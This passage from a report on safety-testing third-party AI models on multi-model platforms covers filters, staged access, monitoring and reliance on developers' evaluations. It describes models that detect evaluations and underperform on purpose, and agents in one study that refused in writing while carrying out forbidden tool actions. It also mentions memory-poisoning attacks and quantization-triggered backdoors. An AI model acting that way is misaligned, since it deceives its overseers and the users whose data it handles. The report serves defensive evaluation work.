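Platforms can do most of this triage by asking questions of fact. Microsoft's staff similarly answer a few factual questions about a planned release of one of its own products, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. "Can the model call tools?" is a better question than "Is the model high-risk?" because two people will usually give the same answer. But a wrong answer can assign a dangerous model to lighter testing, and Microsoft has added quality checks to its process.

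The 20-model study gives some support for judging a model by its relatives. The two Claude models scored within 0.2 points of each other, and OpenAI's three were within 2.4 points. The largest clear gap within these families was 8.2 points, between Amazon's Nova Premier (85.6%) and Nova Pro (77.4%), far less than the 34 points between the best and worst models overall. Microsoft's repeated warnings about Grok models fit the same pattern. But each family came from a single developer, which presumably used similar safety training for all its models, so the pattern may not hold when someone else retrains a model.

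### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has a formal version of this shortcut in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign the code must assess "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, but have fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

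The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) doesn't require a developer to publish a summary of its safety report on such a model. The developer can also skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has drafted a sample policy for developers based on the Code. Under this policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the status also exempts a developer from repeating its full risk assessment every six months, though the developer still has to carry out a full assessment before release.

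To claim the status, the developer compares the two models' benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture. According to the Code, developers usually have this information only about their own models. A platform that wants to use the same reasoning for other companies' models has a weaker basis for it, because it often doesn't know what changed between two versions.

The provision is based on the assumption that models with similar abilities and designs carry similar risks, but a small amount of fine-tuning can make that assumption false. An open-weight model retrained to stop refusing harmful requests can have the same architecture as its tested parent and nearly the same scores for mathematics and coding. An ordinary update can have the same effect by accident, for example if training a model to be more helpful also makes it less cautious.

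The Code partly guards against this. It defines similar models as those with similar tendencies as well as abilities, and it requires developers to compare individual versions, so they can't simply apply the original model's result to a fine-tuned version. METR's draft adds quick automated tests before a model gets new tools and after each round of post-training, when a model usually learns what to refuse.

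A platform can copy that rule by running the same prompts on the old and new versions and comparing the results. If retraining has raised the failure rate to 30%, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 20 harmful prompts is over 99.9%. Any short screen would miss a change from 0.5% to 1%. It would also miss a large change confined to one language or triggered by one unusual phrase, unless a tester happened to include that language or phrase.

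Microsoft's RAMPART framework, released as open source in May 2026, turns past red-team discoveries and incidents into tests that engineers can run automatically whenever a system changes, according to *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (Microsoft, 2026). A library of such tests would quickly show whether an update had reopened an old weakness.

### What automation misses

Automated tools mostly repeat attacks that someone has already invented. The AI Red Teaming Agent includes more than 20 ways to disguise an attack, but a model that resists all of them can still fail against a new one that a person devises. Microsoft's red team still uses people to test new kinds of technology, and has worked, for example, on attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory. Once someone has found an attack, automation is useful for trying it on every model in a catalogue.

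Tests of long agent tasks are harder to automate. An agent might save a misleading note at step 3, then rely on it at step 40 to delete a customer's backups. According to Microsoft, its tool can't test agents built outside Foundry or agents that browse the web or operate a computer. Its simulated tools can return invented data but can't yet imitate how a real system would respond. Its tests for data leaks and prohibited actions use a single turn, in English. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* tested PyRIT, the underlying toolkit, and found gaps in how it tracks an agent's state and analyses behaviour over long tasks.

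Long tasks also produce little evidence relative to their cost. Kaur points out that when each prompt depends on the reply to the previous one, a hundred prompts make up only one trial. If a task takes an hour, 3,000 independent trials take 3,000 hours of running time.

Some harms need a specialist to recognise them. A judge model may detect that a reply contains instructions for making a toxin, but it may not be able to determine whether they would work or go beyond what's in a textbook. It could therefore rate a confident but useless answer as a serious failure and pass a short, accurate hint. For its own technology, Microsoft brought in eight companies and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A platform can't do that for ten models a week, so triage by capability matters most for these harms.

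Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The EU code treats detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming as a form of deception. Automated prompts may make detection easier. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. She had no collection of real attacks for comparison and didn't test whether models notice the difference, but a capable model plausibly could.

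If a model detects that it is being tested, a larger test doesn't help much. A model that refuses everything during a test will refuse the 3,000th prompt for the same reason as the first, so the extra prompts add almost no information about how it will respond to customers. Testers would learn more from making the test harder to recognise, for instance by mixing harmful requests into ordinary work copied from real use.

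## What can protect users while a model is still untested?

A platform can protect users from an unfamiliar model by filtering its inputs and outputs and by limiting who can use it. Both measures work from the first day, before anyone has test results, but a small amount of testing makes them far more useful.

### How a platform-wide filter works

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that check every prompt and reply for all the models Microsoft sells directly, except audio models. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, the classifiers check text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate the severity of what they find as safe, low, medium or high.

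By default, Foundry blocks text rated medium or high severity. A prejudiced opinion or a mildly violent scene in a novel counts as low and goes through. For image models, the default filter also blocks low-severity content. When the filter blocks something, the customer's application gets an error that names the category.

Foundry's default filter applies to serverless text and image models, but customers can switch it off, some interfaces bypass it, and customers who use managed compute have to connect it themselves. Microsoft has trained and tested the filter's classifiers in only eight languages. Korean isn't one of them, so the filter may do little about a model that refuses a request in English but answers it in Korean.

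GitHub filters the prompts and outputs of all Copilot's default models, but its commitment to do so doesn't mention the extra models that users can add in Visual Studio Code.

### How much harm gets past the filter

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are harmful, and c the share of those that the filter catches. The share that reaches users is:

r = p × (1 − c)

If 10% of a model's outputs are harmful and a filter catches 90% of those, the harmful outputs that get through make up 1% of everything the model produces. If the filter catches only 60% of a new model's harmful outputs, that share rises to 4%. A platform that assumed its usual 90% would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

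In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) sent harmful requests to eight open-weight models and checked the replies with Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta. On average, the models complied with 24.6% of requests, and the filter reduced this to 3.6%, catching about 85% of the harmful replies. When the models first fetched a relevant web page, they complied with 46.4% of requests. The filter then caught a slightly higher share, about 89%, but harmful replies still got through for 5.1% of requests because the models produced so many more of them.

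Those averages hide any differences between the eight models, and some evidence suggests that such differences exist. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five filters judge responses from eight models, then judge the same responses again with harmless Wikipedia passages added to the user's question. On average, the filters reversed their verdicts on 8.4% of the responses. Responses from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest reversals with two of the filters and the most with a third. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured changed verdicts, not catch rates, but it suggests that a filter's record on one model poorly predicts its performance on another.

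A platform should therefore test its filter on each new model. This takes much less time than a full evaluation. If 10% of the model's replies to harmful prompts are harmful, 1,000 such prompts will produce about 100 harmful replies. If the filter catches 90 of 100, its true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%, so between 0.5% and 1.8% of all replies to harmful prompts would be harmful and get past the filter. Reading all 1,000 replies at 30 seconds each takes one person about a day. Using a second filter to find the harmful replies would be quicker, but the two filters might miss the same ones.

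If a model gives harmful replies to only 0.1% of prompts, collecting 100 harmful replies could take 100,000 prompts. The filter matters less for such a model, since only 0.1% of its replies would be harmful even if the filter caught nothing.

### Missed harms and wrongful blocks

A filter can reach any catch rate if it blocks enough harmless text as well, so the catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful blocks. Three studies report both:

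- Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 filters on outputs from four models, two of which had been altered to stop refusing. Three other AI models supplied most of the correct labels by majority vote.
- Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested prompt filters on 1,100 dangerous medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones.
- Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings, with the same model behind each. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products, and it finished the tests before 10 March 2025.

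| Study | Filter | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Best-balanced of 18, on final responses | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 1B, on prompts | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Li and colleagues | OpenAI's moderation filter, on prompts | 54% | 0.2% |
| Unit 42 | Platform 1, on prompts | 47% | 0.1% |
| Unit 42 | Platform 2, on prompts | 9% | 0.6% |
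| Unit 42 | Platform 3, on prompts | 7% | 13.1% |

Rows from different studies aren't comparable because the test items differ, but results vary widely within each study. Platform 2 missed only slightly more attacks than Platform 3 and blocked far fewer harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were maths questions. All three platforms blocked at least one harmless request to review code, which suggests that strict filters could cause problems for coding assistants.

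Because most prompts are harmless, even a filter that rarely blocks them by mistake can stop more harmless prompts than harmful ones. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its new filter wrongly blocked about 4% to 5% of ordinary text prompts. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful. A filter with a 4% rate of wrongful blocks would stop about 4,000 harmless prompts and at most 100 harmful ones. Customers who see mostly wrongful blocks have a good reason to switch the filter off.

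Blocking can also replace a good answer with a useless one. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the dangerous medical questions, and Li and colleagues scored it 96 out of 100 for offering safe alternatives. Putting Llama Guard in front of it lowered the unsafe rate to 0.1%, but also lowered the score for safe alternatives to 1.3. Someone asking about an overdose would have received a refusal instead of advice to seek help.

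A filter's results also depend on how attackers phrase their requests. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), one model answered 73.2% of harmful prompts without a filter and 2.4% with one. Most of those prompts came from AdvBench, a public collection of undisguised requests. Wu and colleagues also tested requests hidden in ciphers and other codes. On these, their best-balanced filter's F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 86% to 35% for final responses.

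A platform could keep its filter on a strict setting while a model is new and relax it once the filter has done well on that model's outputs. Customers would face more wrongful blocks for a few weeks, and the platform would have an incentive to finish the test.

### What text filters don't address

Filters detect only particular kinds of text, so they miss many failures. For example, a database query that lets an attacker in looks like ordinary code. Microsoft offers a code check that detects copies of public GitHub code, not security flaws. Copilot's check covers some common flaws, but a programmer still needs a security review to find less obvious ones.

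Bias is even harder to filter. If a model recommends fewer applicants with foreign names, each rejection may look reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares many answers, but a filter checks them one at a time.

Filters also do badly on harms outside their categories. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that Azure's filter caught about 0.5% of test cases based on violations of GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Microsoft didn't design the filter's four categories for privacy, but a customer who knows only that the filter is on might expect it to catch more. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports a similar weakness in specialised filters, which raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but could miss more harms that their documentation doesn't cover.

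The most serious gap concerns agents. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools for work in fields such as medicine and finance, then tried to talk them into forbidden actions. All six sometimes refused in writing but carried out the action anyway. One model replied that it had to follow data protection rules while it was requesting clinical records and exporting a document. A filter that checked only the reply would have passed it as a refusal. Even with system prompts that told the models to check for authorisation, there were still 219 cases in which a model refused in writing but acted anyway.

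Rules on tool calls are better suited to protecting users while a model is untested, and they don't require knowledge of the model. Cartagena and Teixeira used software that checked each call against a written policy and blocked forbidden ones. This reduced leaks of personal data with all six models. But the models attempted forbidden calls just as often with the rules in force, so a month without incidents doesn't mean a platform can safely remove the rules. The rules can also miss a series of calls that are harmless individually but harmful together.

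### Staged access

Staged access limits how many people are exposed to what the filters miss. GitHub describes three stages for Copilot's models and features. The last column of this table is a proposal, not GitHub's policy.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Evidence the platform should have first |
|---|---|---|
| Private preview | Invited customers | A clean file scan, a short automated screen, and a test of the filter on this model's harmful outputs |
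| Public preview | Eligible customers who opt in | Full tests of the weaknesses found so far, published results, and no serious fault left open from the private preview |
| General release | All customers | Results that meet a minimum set before testing, including tests with tools if the model can use them, and a rehearsed way to withdraw it |

GitHub defines release stages by availability and stability. A model in private preview may change significantly, one in public preview works but may have limitations, and a generally available one is fully supported and recommended for production. The definitions don't include a safety result that a model must achieve to reach the next stage. Microsoft used a private preview for Grok 4, but the model card doesn't include the result that ended the preview. No large platform appears to publish a rule that ties a model's release stage to safety results.

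Suppose 20 invited customers each send 500 requests a day for two weeks, and one reply in 10,000 is harmful. They would receive about 14 harmful replies. With 2,000 customers, the total would be about 1,400.

The preview's 140,000 requests can also reveal faults too rare for most test suites, provided somebody notices them. The requests reveal little about attacks, because a platform usually invites customers it trusts. A model shouldn't move to the next stage just because a few weeks have passed without complaints.

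### Routing, labels and approved lists

Automatic routing needs the strictest rule because users don't choose the model. A platform should keep a model out of automatic routing until it has the evidence for general release. GitHub doesn't appear to follow this rule. In May 2026, Copilot's "Auto" setting could choose from nine models, including Raptor mini, which was still in public preview. Auto left out the other four preview models, but GitHub didn't explain why it treated Raptor mini differently. Since June, Auto has also been able to route individual users to the evaluation models.

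Warning labels are the weakest of these protections. They help a developer who is comparing models, but someone using a support assistant built on one of them never sees the label. A platform should remove a label when a new test shows that the weakness it warns about is gone. GitHub cited no such test when it removed the preview label from Microsoft's models.

Approved lists let a customer's administrators decide which models their staff can use. GitHub (2026) introduced rules in May that allow specific models for specific organisations within a company. A bank could use them to run its own staged rollout, starting with its security team before adding other departments. Azure administrators can limit access to models with Azure Policy. Before approving a model, the customer should test it in its own application, with the data, tools and filter settings that staff will use.

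A list gives much better protection if new models start switched off. GitHub comes closest to publishing a rule for this. Its default setting for business customers never switches on open-weight models or models that haven't reached general release. Both criteria are easy to check, but neither depends on safety test results, so the default could switch on a generally available closed model with a poor safety record and leave a well-tested open-weight model off.

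### Monitoring and rollback

Once customers are using a model, the platform can compare it with the model it replaces. Suppose a platform handles 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new model. If the filter blocks 2% of the new model's replies and 1% of the old one's, the platform would need about 2,300 replies from each model, which would take less than three days to collect, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

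Block rates can mislead, however. Suppose that in a red-team test the filter blocks 6% of the replies from each of two models, all of them harmful. If it catches 60% of the first model's harmful replies and 90% of the second's, then harmful replies that get through make up another 4% of the first model's replies but only 0.7% of the second's. The block rates are the same, but about six times as many harmful replies get through from the first model.

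A platform can send a fixed set of harmful prompts through the live service every day and have people check what gets past the filter. This is feasible, since GitHub already repeats its quality tests daily. It also makes more sense than reading a random sample of the replies that passed, which would help in a red-team test but not much with ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rare.

Software can also check for signs that the filter itself is working less well. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a filter's scores and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. The monitor then tries to correct for the change automatically, but this often failed in tests. An alarm should therefore lead to a human review or a return to the previous model.

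Rollback works best if the platform decides in advance what will trigger it, such as any confirmed leak of customer data or a harmful-reply rate above a set limit in the daily test. GitHub doesn't publish the results that would lead it to remove an evaluation model. The platform also needs a tested model to return to. GitHub designates some Copilot models for long-term support and keeps them for a year, which makes them obvious candidates.

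Returning to the old model doesn't undo what an agent did while using the untested one, such as deleting a customer's records or sending them to a stranger. During a preview, the platform should give agents copies of data where it can, and require a person to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It can lift these restrictions one at a time as the model passes tests with each tool.

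## When can a platform rely on the developer's own tests?

A developer can run tests that a platform can't. It has versions of the model with the safeguards removed, and it can pay specialists to judge whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 held-back virology questions and compared the model's answers on other biology tests with those of PhD-level experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel grades nine AI developers. No platform could repeat these tests for ten models a week, and every platform would waste effort by trying.

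The alternative is delegated evaluation, in which the platform relies on tests that someone else has run. When that someone is the developer, the argument has four premises:

1. The developer tested for the harms that matter to the platform's customers.
2. The developer reported the results fully, including the conditions of the test.
3. The platform serves the same system that the developer tested.
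4. Nothing relevant has changed since the test.

The platform needs all four. For example, even an honest and thorough report on a model tested with a filter is weak evidence about the same model without one.

### Did the developer test for the right harms?

Safety reports on the most capable models concentrate on catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. As of June 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 covered all five, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 covered all but manipulation. The institute found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. For GLM 5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, it found only a cybersecurity benchmark score and no risk assessment. These developers may have run tests without publishing them,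 but a platform can't rely on results it hasn't seen.

Developers' written safety policies give a platform little assurance about their testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Its 65 criteria came from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most developers scored close to zero for commitments to look for risks that weren't already on their lists. The scores cover only written commitments, so a developer with a low score may still test well.

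Developers also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% by a more lenient standard. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because an AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded independently. Still, a platform that relied on a promised test could easily miss its removal from the framework.

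Even a perfect framework would leave out most of the risks that worry an ordinary customer. For example, a company building a recruitment assistant has more reason to worry about bias than about bioweapons. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face for safety terms. Only 183 models had any term related to harmful bias, and a model would have counted even if its documentation only warned that it might be biased.

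### What do developers report?

Developers now commonly publish test results in a system card or model card, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the 500 models they studied had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often warned that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests, the failures or the attacks. Platforms can't assume that popular models are better documented, because download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered.

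Developers sometimes release a model before publishing its model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without one, and still hadn't published it when Fortune (2025) reported on the missing card in April. A platform that listed the model on launch day had no published card to rely on.

Some developers' tests cover only part of a release. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card for Thinking alone, as Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out in *the current sota model was released without safety evals*. Pro probably runs the same model several times and picks the best answer. OpenAI had explained a similar omission in its GPT-5 card by calling the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for the Pro version's. That argument is fair for refusals but weaker for abilities, because extra attempts can produce a working answer where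 a single attempt would narrowly fail. OpenAI repeated its biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version for this reason. Mahajan and the co-author found no public sign that it had done so for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Agents have even less documentation. A survey described in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* found only four agents with system cards of their own. A card for the underlying model doesn't cover an agent's planning, memory and tools.

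Published results are also hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 developers an average score of about 40 out of 100. The 2024 average was 58, but many of the questions and some of the companies were different that year. Developers usually disclosed some risk evaluations but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much of the test material overlapped with its training data. A model that has trained on a test's prompts might refuse those prompts but still answer close variants.

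The attack success rate after many attempts, the most useful number for judging the risk from persistent attackers, is often missing too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compiled this rate at 100 attempts for six open models, but it had a reported figure only for DeepSeek V3.2 and estimated the other five.

### Results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report test results both without safeguards, to show what the model could help someone do if its protections failed, and with them, to show how well the protections work. The paper illustrates this with four models that were current at the time.

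They first asked the models questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, worded mildly enough not to trigger refusals. They used this as a substitute for testing versions without safeguards, which they couldn't obtain. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
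|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o was the most worrying because it had the knowledge and often shared it. Both tests were needed to tell the three models apart. GPT-4o looked the same as o1 on the chemistry questions, and o1 looked the same as Gemini on the dangerous requests, even though o1 could do more damage if somebody got round its safeguards. The researchers chose their risk thresholds arbitrarily and described the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

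Safety reporting was worst for open-weight models. In July 2025, Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek R1, which Microsoft had listed six months earlier. Without an evaluation from DeepSeek, Microsoft would have had to rely entirely on its own tests.

A model "without safeguards" can be one that was never trained to refuse, or one that was trained to refuse but runs without the developer's filter. Developers often test the first kind, called a "helpful-only" version. The Future of Life Institute lists tests on such versions, or on versions with reduced refusals, for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. These tests show how bad the worst case could be. But a platform that hosts an open-weight model usually serves the second kind, and neither a helpful-only test nor a test of the developer's finished product provides the results it needs.

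### Is the platform serving the same system?

A model's name identifies only part of what a customer uses. Before reusing a result, the platform should compare at least six things.

| What must match | How the platform's version can differ | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A retrained copy, or another model under the same name | Compare the files' digital fingerprints with the developer's |
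| Numerical precision | Numbers rounded to 8 or 4 bits to save memory | Read the host's settings, or compare outputs |
| System prompt and prompt format | Different standing instructions, or different markers between turns | Inspect the exact text that reaches the model |
| Filters | None, or another company's | Rerun a sample of the developer's attacks |
| Tools | Web search, code execution or a team of agents | Repeat the tests with the tools connected |
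| Reasoning settings | More steps, or several attempts per answer | Test the default and the highest setting |

Hosts run the same open-weight model differently. *DiFR* (2025) compared answers from five public hosts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with those of a reference copy at 16-bit precision, using the same 2,000 prompts at temperature 0. Answers from three hosts (Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra) diverged more from the reference than those from the other two. Heavy rounding could explain this, but so could a harmless difference in prompt format.

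In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which 23 of 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. The providers differed in how much text the model could accept, which features worked and how they reported errors. The researchers work on AI Ping, which routes requests between such providers, so they have an interest in showing that the choice of provider matters. Neither study measured refusals. A host whose answers differ from the reference may be just as safe, but the developer's report can't establish that.

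Customers may not know about the rounding, which engineers call quantization. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper from the team behind the French government's chatbot comparison site, warns that some hosts, notably those the site reaches through OpenRouter, may serve lower-precision versions without disclosing it. Hosts usually do this to save money. But attackers can also build a model so that quantization triggers malicious behaviour, according to research cited in *Broken on Arrival* (2026). A developer or scanner that tested only the full-precision version could miss that behaviour.

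A cloud company that hosts a model's weights can look up their precision, but a gateway has to infer it from the model's answers. *Token Arena* (2026) proposes a check that uses 1,024 fixed prompts to compare a host's output with that of the developer's own service, then labels the host "faithful", "drifted" or "quantized or modified". The evidence that such checks work is mixed. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), every type of test prompt exposed 4-bit rounding in a model with 4 billion parameters, but only some types exposed it in smaller models. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that a dishonest host could also recognise the test prompts and send them to a faithful copy of the model. A gateway should therefore mix its test prompts with ordinary traffic.

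Differences outside the weights can matter more than differences in the weights. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), researchers ran models inside a "map-reduce" set-up, which splits a task into parts and combines the answers. The share of safe answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by between 1 and 38 percentage points, depending on the model, so a platform can't adjust the developer's score by a standard amount. Refusals depend on the service as well as the model. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of 18 models' responses to biology prompts, concludes that refusals are best understood by access path and not by model weights. The same Claude model could plausibly refuse different requests on two platforms.

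### Has anything changed since the test?

A developer can change a model after testing it but before releasing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety evaluations, although it described the changes in its documentation. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting template in which developers state whether their results came from a version other than the one they released. A platform could ask every developer for the same information before listing a model.

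After release, the model behind a name can change while the name stays the same, as with OpenRouter's "Claude Opus Latest". Google offers similar aliases for Gemini and automatically redirects them to its newest stable version, according to documentation quoted in *Silent Updates* (2026). If a platform tests the model behind an alias in March and Google redirects the alias in April, the March results apply to a model that customers no longer get.

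The usual remedy is version pinning, where the platform or customer requests a dated version and gets it until the developer retires it. Pinning keeps the weights the same but not necessarily the filters or the system prompt, and it can delay security improvements as well as unwanted changes. It also isn't available for models that developers update continually.

Platforms therefore need repeated tests as well. For example, a platform might send a model 100 harmful prompts a day and raise an alarm at five or more failures. If an update raised the model's failure rate from 1% to 10%, the first day's run would have about a 98% chance of raising the alarm. If the rate stayed at 1%, a false alarm would occur about once every nine or ten months. A rise to 2% would take nearly three weeks to detect on average. These figures assume that replies are independent, so the platform should adjust the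 threshold once it has seen how much the results vary from day to day.

An old report still has some value when a new version arrives. Contreras's 20-model study found less variation within model families than between them, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found the same pattern in how models refuse. For example, the rate of harmful compliance on a test about hateful text stayed below 0.12% from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B.

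Developers could make old reports easier to reuse by stating which earlier results still apply. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) recommends this for information about how developers train their models, and it would also work for safety results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro safety report for more detail, so a platform at least knows where to look. Platforms should also check newer reports for corrections to earlier ones. According to *Silent Updates*, xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

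### A 1% score with a filter the platform doesn't have

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 attacks to its own service with its filter on, and ten succeed. The developer reports an attack success rate of 1%. A platform then downloads the weights and serves them with no filter.

The result establishes that the model and filter together resisted most of these attacks. It also gives a rough minimum for the bare weights, because removing a filter that only blocks text shouldn't make the attacks less successful. But it gives almost no maximum. If the filter caught a share c of the harmful outputs, and r is the reported rate, the bare model's rate is r / (1 − c):

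| Share of harmful outputs the filter caught | Success rate on the bare weights |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

The last row is not far-fetched, since the Jev filter cut the number of harmful prompts that one model answered by about 97%.

The developer could narrow the range without running another test by reporting separately how many attacks the model declined and how many the filter blocked. *UniSAFE* (2026), which tests models that handle both text and images, makes this distinction. Suppose the model declined 590 of the developer's 1,000 attacks, the filter blocked 400, and the other 10 succeeded. The model would presumably decline the same 590 without the filter, so between 1% and 41% of the attacks would succeed, which is still a wide range.

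Three short checks would close most of the remaining gap:

1. The platform compares the weights' digital fingerprint with the developer's and notes the precision at which it runs them. This takes minutes.
2. It sends 300 of the developer's attacks, drawn from every type, to the bare weights. If the true rate is 1%, about three will succeed, and the chance of nine or more is under 1%. If the true rate is 10%, about 30 will succeed. One person can read 300 replies in two and a half hours.
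3. It repeats the run with its own filter, if it plans to offer one, to measure what customers will receive.

If the developer won't share its attacks, the platform can write its own and send them to both the developer's service and the bare weights. A much higher success rate against the bare weights would suggest that the developer's filter was stopping most of the attacks.

These checks show whether the 1% also holds on the platform. They don't cover harms the developer never tested for, and the results no longer apply if a customer retrains the weights.

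### Leaving the testing to the customer

Customers know things about the final use that neither the developer nor the platform can know. A hospital, for example, knows which records its assistant can open and what a wrong answer would do to a patient. Mistral, which received the lowest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, made a version of this argument in its defence. It told Axios that its models are open-weight, so businesses decide how to deploy them and can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

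That arrangement may be reasonable for a bank with a security team. A five-person company that picked a model from a platform's list probably has nobody who can design an attack, check a judge model or recognise a dangerous chemistry answer. It also can't easily find out whether a gateway's host has rounded the model's weights.

The time testing takes is a problem even for customers who know how to do it. If 1,000 customers each spend two and a half hours reading replies to the same 300 attacks, they spend 2,500 hours on work the platform could have done once. Most will sensibly skip the testing, and some will assume the platform has already done it.

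Customers may also lack permission to run their own tests. Red teaming involves sending harmful requests, which an abuse-detection system may mistake for real misuse, so even a careful customer could lose its account. Wan and colleagues check whether developers disclose their policy on legal action against outsiders who test in good faith. A customer on a multi-model platform may need both the developer and the platform to agree not to take legal action over such testing.

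The platform is better placed than its customers to test the parts they all use, including the weights, the numerical precision and the default filter. It can then give customers the results, the exact settings and an account on which they are allowed to run attacks. Customers can then concentrate on testing their own data, instructions and tools. Microsoft advises customers to do their own testing, which fits this division of work for the models it has evaluated. For the rest of its catalogue, customers are left to test the shared parts as well.

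## How could platforms and outside evaluators share the testing?

If 20 platforms each run a full test on the same ten new models every month, they run 200 full tests between them. Ten would be enough if they shared the results. Each platform would also need a short check of its own set-up, because the system it serves may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

At two team-weeks per full test, the 200 separate tests would take 400 team-weeks and the ten shared ones would take 20. If each short check takes half a day, the 200 checks add another 20 team-weeks. The total of 40 is a tenth of the original. More generally, if N platforms list a model, a full test costs F and a short check costs c, then sharing costs this fraction of testing separately:

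(F + N × c) / (N × F) = 1/N + c/F

With two platforms, the fraction is 55%. With hundreds, it approaches 5% but never goes below it, because every platform still has to do its own checks. Once about 20 platforms have joined, making the checks cheaper saves more than recruiting new members.

The calculation assumes that all the platforms list the same models. That is roughly true of the Claude models, which are on Foundry, Copilot, Bedrock and OpenRouter. But an obscure upload that nobody has tested may be on only one platform, in which case sharing the testing saves nothing.

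Platforms also have reasons not to share. A published result helps rivals that paid nothing for it, so each platform gains by waiting for another to do the work. A bad result may annoy a developer whose models the platform wants to sell. Some sharing happens anyway. Microsoft described Grok 4 in a model card as "less aligned" than other models it sold, and any rival considering Grok 4 could read that warning for free.

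### Common benchmarks

A common benchmark fixes the prompts and scoring rules, so scores from different testers are comparable, unlike the attack success rates that Fox and Cisco measured. Microsoft and other members of MLCommons, an industry consortium, contribute to its safety benchmark programme, AILuminate. According to Microsoft, one working group on languages and cultures covers six locales. Another is still discussing how to measure psychosocial risks, such as a chatbot giving unqualified advice or mishandling a crisis.

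A benchmark saves platforms the work of writing tests, but somebody still has to run them. A platform can benefit from running the benchmark on its own deployment, with its own filter and settings, because it gets a comparable score and checks its set-up at the same time. The main drawback is that benchmarks are slow to develop. Running a finished one may take hours, but a consortium needs far longer to agree on what counts as harmful, so benchmarks suit familiar harms better than new attacks.

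### A public tracker

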